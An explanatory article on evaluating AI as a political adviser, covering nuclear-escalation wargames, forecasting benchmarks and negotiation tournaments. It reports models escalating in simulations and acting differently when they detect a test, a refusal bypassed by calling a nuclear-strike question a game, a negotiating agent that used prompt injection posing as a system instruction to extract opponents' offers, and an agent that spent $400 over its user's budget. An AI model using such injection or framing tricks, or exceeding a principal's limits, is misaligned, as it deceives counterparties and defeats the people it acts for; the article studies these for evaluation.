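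In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand, a research engineer at Prime Intellect, responds to an informal test in which a Chinese model accepted a coming invasion of Taiwan while Claude tried to keep the island independent. He suggests removing every clue to the real countries. If the models' decisions converged once Taiwan had an invented name, the difference would have come from what they had learned about Taiwan and China, not from how they reason about invasions. But the renamed version can't replace the original, because a real adviser needs to know about the actual countries.

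Rewording had a smaller effect in Jensen's benchmark. Three of the eight models chose nuclear options significantly more often when the prompt said that the country's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The largest increase was 8.3 percentage points, for DeepSeek. All the prompts were in English, however, and Jensen and colleagues note Touchent's finding in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

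Rewording can't reveal a problem with the game's rules. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player strategy game, a rush to nuclear weapons was the dominant pattern, at 78 per cent under the consistent version of the rules. The paper attributes this largely to rules that let players launch in secret and at the same time, rather than to a failure to understand deterrence. Designers could test this explanation by changing the launch rule and seeing whether the rush disappears.

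### Telling a model that the stakes are real

Models might also launch nuclear weapons in games because they treat the games as harmless. John Chen, one of the researchers behind CivBench, which rated models' skill at *Civilization V*, noticed that many models were quick to use nuclear weapons once they had them. In *To Nuke or Not to Nuke*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) returned to the recorded games to see what would change this.

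Players in those games set their willingness to use nuclear weapons on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (whenever tactical conditions allow), with 50 as the default. The researchers found 130 tense moments when a model had raised this setting by at least 10 points or set it to 80 or more. They put 13 models in the same positions, three times each, under every combination of three changes to the prompt:

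- They added a request to consider the ethical impact of decisions, with nuclear harm to civilians as an example.
- They told the model that it was the leader of a civilisation, that this was not a game, and that its actions had real-world impacts.
- They removed the reasons that the previous player had written for its earlier decisions.

The ethical request lowered the setting by 9.5 points on average, and removing the earlier reasons lowered it by 7.1. Telling the models that the stakes were real had no reliable effect on its own. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, it weakened the ethical request, which lowered the setting by 22.5 points alone but by only 3.1 when the prompt also said that this was not a game. No combination of changes reliably stopped the models from escalating.

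With the original prompt, the 13 models raised the setting by only 0.4 to 7.4 points on average, which was less than the original players had raised it. This is partly because the researchers chose moments when the original player had escalated, and a new player in the same position would often escalate less. The experiment can therefore show what makes escalation more or less likely, but not how often a model would escalate over a whole game. The setting only authorises a launch, and the game's software determines whether it happens.

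The effect of removing the earlier reasons points to a risk in long simulations. The prompt presented those reasons as the model's own, although a different model had often written them, and a model that reads fifty turns of arguments for war may simply continue them. Touchent's test carries the same risk, because it gives the model nine rounds of prewritten escalation and asks only for the tenth decision.

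Chen and colleagues could not reliably convince the models that they weren't playing a game, so the weak effect of the "real stakes" prompt doesn't show that models would behave the same way in reality. But in 880 samples of reasoning that mentioned ethics, only about one in seven defended escalation by saying it was a game or simulation, while about half appealed to deterrence and 39 per cent to a critical situation. This is at best suggestive evidence that the game setting wasn't the main reason for escalation, because written reasoning may leave out what drove a decision.

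Prompts can also reduce escalation in other simulations. According to Chen and colleagues, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) replicated Rivera's study and found that asking models for private thoughts about how to de-escalate substantially reduced escalation. Rivera's result still matters, because a model that avoids escalation only when prompted to is a risk in any office where people forget the prompt.

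### What a worrying result is worth

These tests are worth running if they reveal a dangerous tendency early enough for someone to investigate it, even if they don't predict what a model would do in a real crisis. Payne's games, for example, give any government that plans to use a model under time pressure a reason to test it with and without a deadline. Otherwise, officials might discover only during a crisis that the model behaves dangerously under a deadline.

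Reassuring results are weaker evidence than alarming ones. Claude never reached all-out war in its 14 appearances in Payne's games, but even if those appearances had been independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate of all-out war would be about 19 per cent.

These simulations may not show how a model would act in a real crisis, because a model playing a national leader may be writing fiction, and escalation makes a better story than a peaceful ending. Brand makes a similar point about Chen's experiment, in which the model is still operating the controls of a computer game and may not treat the situation as serious. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Touchent found direct evidence that the fictional frame affects what models do. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine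 took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

This finding weakens any claim that a model's choices in a game show what it would advise when asked about a real crisis. It also means that a user can get past a refusal by calling the question a game, and military planners who did so would often be telling the truth. Lamparth and colleagues note that war games have long influenced weapons purchases, military campaigns and foreign policy. If a model plays the adversary in such a game and escalates too readily, the planners may buy the wrong weapons or expect the wrong war, even though the model never advised anyone to launch an attack.

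If a model will advise officials directly, evaluators should ask it for advice in the form officials would use, with the same documents, instructions and tools. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing these complete systems separately, because each may behave differently from the basic model. The test could include requests for more information, private messages to the other side and consultation with allies, which Jensen and colleagues left out of their multiple-choice questions.

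## Forecasting accuracy as a proxy for judgement

Forecasting is the easiest part of political judgement to verify. Real events, unlike a crisis simulation, can show whether an adviser read a situation correctly, provided the adviser turned that reading into a forecast. An official who writes that a ceasefire "may well hold" can claim to have been right whatever happens. If the official instead gives it a 70 per cent chance of holding until 1 June, anyone can check the forecast on 2 June, and a hundred such forecasts provide a record to compare with other people's.

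Forecasting also avoids contamination, because a model can't be trained on events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes this point in its description of ForecastBench, the main benchmark in this field. The protection applies only to live questions. In a backtest, evaluators ask about past events as if they were still to come, and the answer may be in the training data or turn up in a web search.

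### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. For n yes-or-no questions,

Brier score = [(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²] / n

where p is the probability given to an event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Here are two invented forecasters answering the same three questions.

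| Question | Answer | Forecaster A | Squared error | Forecaster B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the ceasefire hold until 1 June? | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Will the finance minister resign by then? | No | 40% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Will the central bank raise interest rates? | No | 30% | 0.09 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Brier score | | | 0.137 | | 0.220 |

B was closer on two of the three questions but has the worse score, because squaring the errors makes a confident mistake count heavily. B did only slightly better than the 0.25 that someone would score by saying 50 per cent every time.

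The formula also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 90 per cent to look decisive, or 50 per cent to hedge, worsens the expected score to 0.25.

A Brier score means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were. A forecaster can get close to zero, a perfect score, by predicting only near-certain events such as the sun rising. Evaluators therefore have to give all forecasters the same questions or adjust for difficulty, and much of the debate about AI forecasting is over how to make that adjustment.

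### Tetlock's studies

The psychologist Philip Tetlock was the first to score political experts in this way on a large scale. From the 1980s he collected forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and waited up to two decades for the outcomes. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that the average expert did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts who drew on many ideas forecast more accurately than those who explained everything with one big idea.

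Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others then ran the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence agencies' research arm sponsored from 2011. They called the most accurate volunteers, about 2 per cent, *superforecasters*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* recounts a 2015 finding by Mellers and colleagues that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

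Superforecasters aren't always more accurate than specialists. In 2022, a tournament on risks such as nuclear war and pandemics brought together 169 people from both groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. An AI as accurate as a superforecaster may therefore not be more accurate than a ministry's own experts on the country concerned.

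### How ForecastBench works

The same institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *market questions*, taken from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on or predict events. The other half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from databases of conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia pages. The overall score weights the two halves equally.

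Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one round in July 2024, and the current AI systems have answered entirely different questions. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), used the benchmark's published code and data to reconstruct how it bridges this gap for market questions:

1. It takes the market price on the day that forecasts are due, treats it as a forecast, and works out its squared error. This is the question's difficulty.
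2. It subtracts the difficulty from the forecaster's own squared error, so a negative result means that the forecaster beat the market.
3. It averages the results, adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions, and converts the total to a scale called the Brier Index, which is (1 − √total) × 100. A perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50 per cent gets 50.

On the 57 market questions from their round that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding the average difficulty of 0.0769 gives 0.0596, for an index of 75.6. The leading AI system, from Cassi AI, had a difference of −0.0220 on other questions and an index of 76.6. Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters in general did on them.

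The adjustment is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market doesn't depend on how hard the questions are. Dominus found that the average entrant does relatively better where the market is uncertain, which violates this condition. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their result by only 0.0006, so this flaw seems to matter little for the comparison people care about.

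### From a human lead to likely parity

In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported that superforecasters led LLMs by 0.017 Brier points in January 2026. They described this gap as about one year of progress, since the best adjusted LLM score had improved over a year from 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.102 for an early version of Grok 4.20. Extrapolating the trend, they expected LLMs to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

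AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's system had also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first system to do so. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, and the values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these is evidence of a difference, but a noisy comparison can miss a real one. The institute wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

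The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which people and AI systems answer the same live questions. In the spring of 2026, ten of its professional forecasters competed against a team made from the ten best of 173 bots. They answered 99 questions on subjects from petrol prices to elections. Metaculus picked the bots based on their answers to other questions, so a bot couldn't join the team by being lucky on these 99. It also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

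For an event that happens, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability). If the bots' probability was 60 per cent and the professionals' was 80 per cent, the bots score −28.8, and a score of zero is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
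| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, the bots would average −20 if they gave the right answer a probability of 41 per cent whenever the professionals gave it 50. They would average −1.25 if they gave it 49.4 per cent. Neither of the last two gaps is statistically significant, and the spring result is compatible with anything from a professional lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4. Individual professionals still have an edge over individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

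This is faster than Metaculus expected. When Metaculus (2026) launched the current version of the contest in February, it projected that AI would pass the professionals in mid-2027. But that projection was for single models with a standard prompt, whereas the best bots combine several models with their own search software.

In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. In July Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15 per cent chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The Cup has only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so luck plays a large part in who wins. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies whose bots do well in the Cup, likens its results to exhibition matches.

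The tie between AI and human forecasters may not last. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two sceptics of rapid AI progress, have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of the remaining error is due to chance. The 2026 results fit their prediction, but they are also consistent with AI having just reached the human level and continuing to improve.

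### Objections to the parity claim

The most detailed criticism comes from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project. It sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but several of its points are sound.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises ForecastBench for comparing improving machines with a "frozen" human result from 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which the company says are consistently more accurate than individuals. Difficulty adjustment can correct for different questions but not for different working conditions. The institute behind ForecastBench has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the old baseline, but Good Judgment fears it will repeat the same design.

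The human side also has an advantage. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier results objected that they compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. This matters less for Cassi's system, which combines several models. The Metaculus contest is the best reply to the complaint about the baseline, because its professionals forecast in 2026, could discuss every question, and still came out roughly level with the AI. But they probably had help from AI themselves, since De Neufville writes that top forecasters already use it to find information. New human baselines therefore increasingly measure people working with AI.

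Another objection, made by a superforecaster in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, is that so many systems have entered ForecastBench that one was bound to pass by luck. To test how much luck could explain, Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price that forecasters saw in the question. 442 entries did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median did significantly better, but chance alone would be expected to produce about two such results.

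Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi deserve the more lenient test because other people had singled them out weeks before. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for its position on the same leaderboard. Still, luck can't easily explain the general pattern. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions, and Metaculus found near-parity with a team it had selected using separate questions.

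Good Judgment also argues that the questions favour whoever can look up the most data. The institute accepts that this is true of dataset questions, but it can be true of market questions too. One of the company's examples is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which it calls a dataset question in market clothing. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* also points out that short-term questions resolve first and so dominate the early scores.

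De Neufville says that looking things up is a large part of forecasting. He used to think that hard-to-quantify judgement mattered more, but now suspects that people often rely on it because proper analysis would take too long. For one question, the system he works with read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This is a good argument for using AI on questions with plenty of data, but it is less reassuring about a secret negotiation, where there may be nothing to look up.

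The most serious objection is that a model could get a respectable score by copying the market price, and so the judgement of the people who trade on the market. Forecasters on ForecastBench see the price when they answer a market question, and the answers of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the price and reconsiders if the two are far apart, which improves its Brier score by nearly 0.01.

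Dominus calculated what a pure copier would get, which makes the objection much more precise.

| Forecaster on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, with the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system, with access to the price | 76.6 |

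The models in the first two rows lacked the search tools that competitors use, and most of their apparent skill came from the price. They would have done better by repeating it. The last two rows show that Cassi's system and the superforecasters did more than copy the price, but their margins over copying it are small and uncertain. Parity on this half of the benchmark therefore means that people and machines improved on the same price by similar small amounts.

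The Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of American interest-rate decisions with the market's. It found that the system matched the market but did not beat it, and relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. This difference would matter to a foreign ministry because most of its questions have no market. Evaluators could find out how much an AI depends on prices by writing questions that no market covers and blocking its access to prices from related markets.

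### From predicting to deciding

Even a perfect score on all these questions would not show that an AI can give good advice. De Neufville observes that decision-makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome. They need to know why it is likely and what would change it. To choose between options, they need a forecast conditional on each one, but only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked against what happens.

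Suppose a minister is deciding whether to lower the speed limit on country roads. Two advisers estimate the chance that fewer than 500 people will die on those roads next year.

| | If the limit is lower | If the limit stays | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Adviser B | 60% | 58% | 2 points |

The minister lowers the limit, and 470 people die. Both advisers get a squared error of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, although A had given a strong reason for the change and B almost none. The forecasts in the second column, for the option the minister didn't choose, can never be scored. A longer record of the same kind wouldn't help, because evaluators could still score only the forecasts for options that ministers chose. If the minister lowered the limit on a random half of the roads, evaluators could score both columns, but few decisions about war or treaties can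 be split up like that.

Scoring only the chosen option can also reward forecasters who predict what follows a decision without knowing what the decision causes. Governments tend to lower speed limits after an unusually deadly year, and the following year is usually closer to normal. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict that deaths will fall after the limit is lowered, even if the change does nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) gives the example of an opposition party that wins because the economy is already bad. A forecast that the economy will be bad if the party wins is accurate, but it is useless as advice because voting for the party doesn't cause the bad economy. Forecasters can reduce the problem by including such causes, like the state of the economy, in the condition. At least one company tries this with AI, but nobody has published a study of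 how well it works.

The table also contains only the options somebody thought of. Speed cameras on the ten most dangerous roads might save more lives than a lower limit, but a forecasting contest would give an adviser no credit for suggesting them. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane of Mantic, a forecasting company that has worked for the British government, claims that the most advanced systems now also write their own forecasting questions. That would help an adviser look further ahead, but the adviser would still need to devise a good plan.

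Someone also has to decide how much each aim matters. Even if adviser A is right, the minister must decide whether the lives saved are worth millions of hours of longer journeys. An unlikely goal may still be worth pursuing. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between America and China to slow down AI, verified by monitoring data centres, and they answered 1 and 2.2 per cent. Someone who thinks such a treaty vital could accept either estimate and keep working for it, because neither shows how much that work would raise the chance.

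### Testing conditional forecasts

Researchers have begun to test whether models can forecast the effects of a choice. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts it spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters on these, and they were working on a new test. This evidence is second-hand and partly opinion, but it is a reason not to assume that parity on ForecastBench carries over to conditional questions.

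A simulated world lets researchers observe what happens under both options. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a free game similar to the Civilization series. They gave models a report on the game at turn 60, copied the saved game, changed one thing in the copy, and let the computer play on. In two pilot experiments, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. All nine models forecast the altered world better when they knew about the change. Announcing a change that altered nothing hardly affected the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Lee and colleagues call these experiments demonstrations, and two kinds of change are too few to support broad conclusions about skill in general.

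Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, went further with the same game, using 475 worlds, eleven models and eleven kinds of change. They compared each altered game with an unaltered copy and scored the size of the predicted effects:

score = 1 − (sum of the errors in the predicted effects) / (sum of the real effects, ignoring their signs)

A model that predicts no effect scores zero. If a gift of money adds 10 to a treasury by a later turn and the model predicts 25, the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero. GLM-5.3, the best at ordinary forecasts of quantities, scored −0.25, and Claude Opus 5 came closest to zero with −0.08. Most models predicted the direction of effects better than chance but overestimated their size, and many changed their forecasts about as much for trivial edits as for real ones. In a ministry, such forecasts would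 make proposed policies look more important than they are.

The task isn't impossible, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from −0.60 to 0.13 when it had calculation tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. However, no such manual exists for real politics.

Li and colleagues also tested whether better forecasters give better advice. Four models advised a player run by one of the four, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and the researchers measured how much better the player's plans were with advice than when it reviewed them by itself. The first three columns give each adviser's score as a share of the estimated maximum.

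| Adviser | Ordinary forecasts | Inferring hidden facts | Effects of a change | Gain in game score from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | −0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | +1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | +1.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | +0.19 |

The most accurate forecaster gave the worst advice. The advisers rank in the same order by gain as by how well they inferred hidden facts, such as how aggressive a rival is. With four advisers, any one column has a 1 in 24 chance of matching by luck, so this is only weak evidence. In one game, Opus noticed that the player had treated a possible defeat as certain and told it to spend its remaining gold on a single defender, which saved two cities. In another, Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came.

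*No Note Is an Island* (2026) applies the same idea to real policies by asking models and twelve people to forecast the effects of five policy changes on Weibo, a Chinese social network where users attach fact-checking notes to posts. The forecasters read the policy and up to 90 days of earlier data, then predict whether each of four measures of activity will rise, fall or stay about the same over two later periods, for a total of 40 questions. A statistical model fitted to the earlier data estimates what would have happened without the policy, and a difference of more than 20 per cent from that estimate counts as an effect.

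This method gives every question an answer without a second Weibo for comparison, but the answer's accuracy depends on the statistical model. If a scandal doubled the number of notes in the week of a policy change, the method would attribute the increase to the policy. The questions also share five events, so they provide far fewer than 40 independent tests. A government could use the method on its own past decisions wherever it has frequent data from before and after, such as hospital admissions or traffic. It could not do so for a treaty it has negotiated once in forty years, because it would have no earlier data to fit the model to.

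## Negotiation, mediation and cooperation

In negotiation, mediation and resource sharing, the result depends on everyone taking part, so an AI that does well with one set of partners may do badly with another. A forecaster's score, by contrast, depends on the forecasts and on what happens.

### The same agent with different partners

Suppose evaluators test two AI agents, meaning language models that act for someone without asking permission at each step. One bargains firmly and the other accommodates. Here are their invented scores, in points per negotiation.

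| | With a flexible partner | With a stubborn partner | Average if 80% of partners are flexible | Average if 20% are flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm agent | 70 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Accommodating agent | 50 | 35 | 47 | 38 |

The firm agent ranks first whenever more than about 43 per cent of the partners are flexible. Whoever chooses the partners therefore largely determines which agent wins, perhaps without realising it.

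*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a card game. Four players collect sets of animals through auctions and hidden offers, and a player can bluff by offering worthless money cards face down. The researchers had each of six language models play against three simple programs, in varying mixes. The hardest mix included two copies of a program that tracked every card it saw and estimated its opponents' money, and only Gemini 3 Flash won most of its games against that mix. Five of the six models won more often when the mix instead included two copies of a program that budgeted cautiously. Each model played only four games against each mix, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

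Fixed programs make a fair test in one respect, since every model meets the same opponents and evaluators can use them again years later. But developers can also tune a model to beat them. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe a test that guards against this by keeping the final partners and situations secret, as a teacher keeps back the exam questions. The partners behave in different ways. Some always help, some never budge, and some cooperate only if others do. The test puts the agent into two kinds of group:

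- In a *resident* group, most members are copies of the agent and a few are outsiders. This shows whether the copies keep cooperating when a newcomer tries to take advantage of them.
- In a *visitor* group, the agent is in the minority among players of another kind. This shows whether it notices how the group does things and fits in.

The visitor test is closer to diplomacy, because a government can choose its own negotiator but not the other side's. Resident groups would matter more if many governments used the same model.

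### What to count in a negotiation

Researchers usually measure how much value an agent claims for its own side, how much the two sides gain together, how often they reach a deal, and how satisfied the other side is afterwards. These measures can conflict even in a small negotiation.

Suppose a tenant and a landlord are negotiating the rent and the length of a lease. The tenant cares most about the rent and would like a short lease, while the landlord cares most about having a tenant for a long time.

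| Term | Points for the tenant | Points for the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Low rent | 60 | 0 |
| Middle rent | 30 | 15 |
| High rent | 0 | 30 |
| One-year lease | 30 | 0 |
| Two-year lease | 15 | 30 |
| Three-year lease | 0 | 60 |

If the landlord and tenant fail to agree, each gets 20 points from finding someone else. The tenant could send one of three agents. The first insists on a low rent and a two-year lease, which many landlords refuse. The second offers a long lease in return for a low rent, but explaining the exchange takes time, and some talks run out of time. The third proposes the middle of both ranges, and every landlord accepts.

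| Agent | Tenant's points in a deal | Landlord's points in a deal | Joint points | Rate of agreement | Tenant's average, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insists | 75 | 30 | 105 | 50% | 47.5 |
| Trades | 60 | 60 | 120 | 80% | 52 |
| Splits | 45 | 45 | 90 | 100% | 45 |

Each agent comes first on at least one measure. Ranking them by satisfaction could give another order, because a landlord who never hears about the possible trade may be happy with 45 points.

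Researchers also compare deals with the best ones available. A deal is *Pareto-efficient* if no other deal would help one side without hurting the other. Splitting fails this test because both sides would prefer the trade. Insisting passes, although it leaves the landlord with only 30 points. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports the distance to the nearest Pareto-efficient deal and to the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over no deal. In this example, the Nash solution is the trade, whose product is (60 − 20) × (60 − 20) = 1,600, compared with 625 for splitting and 550 for insisting.

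The rate of agreement is the easiest outcome to measure, but it can be misleading. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), model customers and suppliers reached a deal in 159 of 162 negotiations, but only 77.4 per cent of the contracts had at least a 95 per cent chance of satisfying their terms. A simple program that made concessions by rule did better than the models.

Agents can also reach many deals by giving in. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and statistical agents in the same trading game. The language models made cautious offers and accepted most of those they received, while the statistical agents bargained hard and often rejected offers. People made concessions out of a sense of fairness. According to the study, similar total gains can hide these differences, which would matter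 once the partners changed. A model that accepts most offers may do well among other cautious models and then lose heavily to a hard bargainer.

The choice of baseline matters too. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the seller's minimum was $225,000 and people settled at about $230,000, the midpoint between the two sides' limits. Two small OpenAI models tended to settle near $225,000 whichever side they were on, which gave them no gain as sellers and all the available gain as buyers. The study counts even the buyers' result against them because it didn't balance the two sides' interests, but a buyer's employer might consider it a success.

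*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) argues that firms need to know whether an agent advances their interests, not whether it bargains like a human. It therefore compares supply-chain negotiations with a theoretical equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given what it can infer from the other's offers. This gives evaluators a reference point without recruiting human participants. But equilibrium play is the best reply only to an opponent who also plays the equilibrium, so an agent might earn more by exploiting a real opponent's mistakes.

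### The MIT negotiation competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) reports the largest test of how instructions affect AI negotiators, held online in February 2025. Its 278 participants, who included students, academics and practitioners, came from more than 40 countries, and each wrote a prompt for an AI negotiator. They practised on the sale of a used lamp, then saw how their agent handled the sale of a table that they hadn't known about beforehand. After revising their prompts, they entered a tournament in which every agent negotiated with every other.

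The final round had three exercises. In one, the agents haggled over the price of a chair, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The other two, a rental contract and a job offer, involved several issues, which left room for trades like the one in the lease example. The agents completed 180,098 negotiations, including those in the preliminary round. The researchers scored them on the four measures and on how many turns they took.

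GPT-4.5 rated every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness and pushing for one's own side). Overall, warm agents reached more deals, earned more for themselves, created more joint value and left the other side more satisfied.

The results change when failed negotiations are excluded. In the multi-issue exercises, warm agents then earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than submissive ones. Warmth apparently helped by making agreement more likely, not by winning better terms. Excluding failed negotiations may also overstate the benefit of dominance, because the deals that dominant agents complete may be mostly with flexible partners.

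MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two entries with contrasting instructions. An agent called "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above everything else, then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well on all four measures.

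Other agents succeeded with methods that would not work on a person. "Inject+Voss" used *prompt injection*, which plants instructions that a model mistakes for legitimate ones. It sent its opponents a message that looked like an official system instruction. The message asked them to list their opening, middle and final offers and promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. In an earlier version of the analysis, which covered about 120,000 negotiations, this agent ranked first for value claimed and in the bottom 4 per cent for its opponents' satisfaction. The overall winner, "NegoMate", systematically worked out its priorities and the point at which it should walk away before making offers.

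These results support using warmth to avoid deadlock, at least among agents like these, but they don't show that making a given prompt warmer would improve it. The researchers didn't assign warmth at random, and people who wrote friendly prompts may also have written better ones. The satisfaction ratings also came from AI agents. In a validation study, their correlation with human ratings was 0.576, so they account for only about a third of the variation in human ratings.

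Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, suggests in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. The exercises were also single encounters, so they didn't test how a tactic affects later deals. A negotiator who tricks a supplier into revealing its lowest price may win that contract, but the supplier may then refuse to deal with it again.

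### Agents that bargain for real people

In tournaments, the deals have no consequences for real people. In December 2025, Anthropic had copies of its model Claude trade real belongings for 69 of its employees, each with a $100 budget. Claude interviewed every participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what price. The agents then posted adverts and haggled on the company's messaging system, and nobody could intervene. They agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

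Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) also contains a hidden experiment. The company ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run counted. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The parallel runs therefore show what the same person would have got with a different negotiator.

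People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the average price was $20.05. Opus sellers also received more from Haiku buyers than from Opus buyers ($24.18 versus $18.63 on average), although these averages may cover different items.

The participants barely seemed to notice the loss, and rated deals by the two models almost identically for fairness, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are losing out. The survey is weaker evidence for this than the price data are for the loss itself. If people had ranked the two runs at random, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would occur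 about a third of the time, but the survey also doesn't rule out that a modest majority could tell the difference.

Evaluators therefore shouldn't rely on a client's satisfaction alone, and prices alone can mislead too. One agent bought its client a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which would look like a good deal if the price was low. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent whose user hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent negotiated the usual price of $1,000 down to $900 and bought the phone at $400 over budget. A test that scored discounts would have rewarded it. Evaluators should check whether an agent stayed within its instructions before they score the price.

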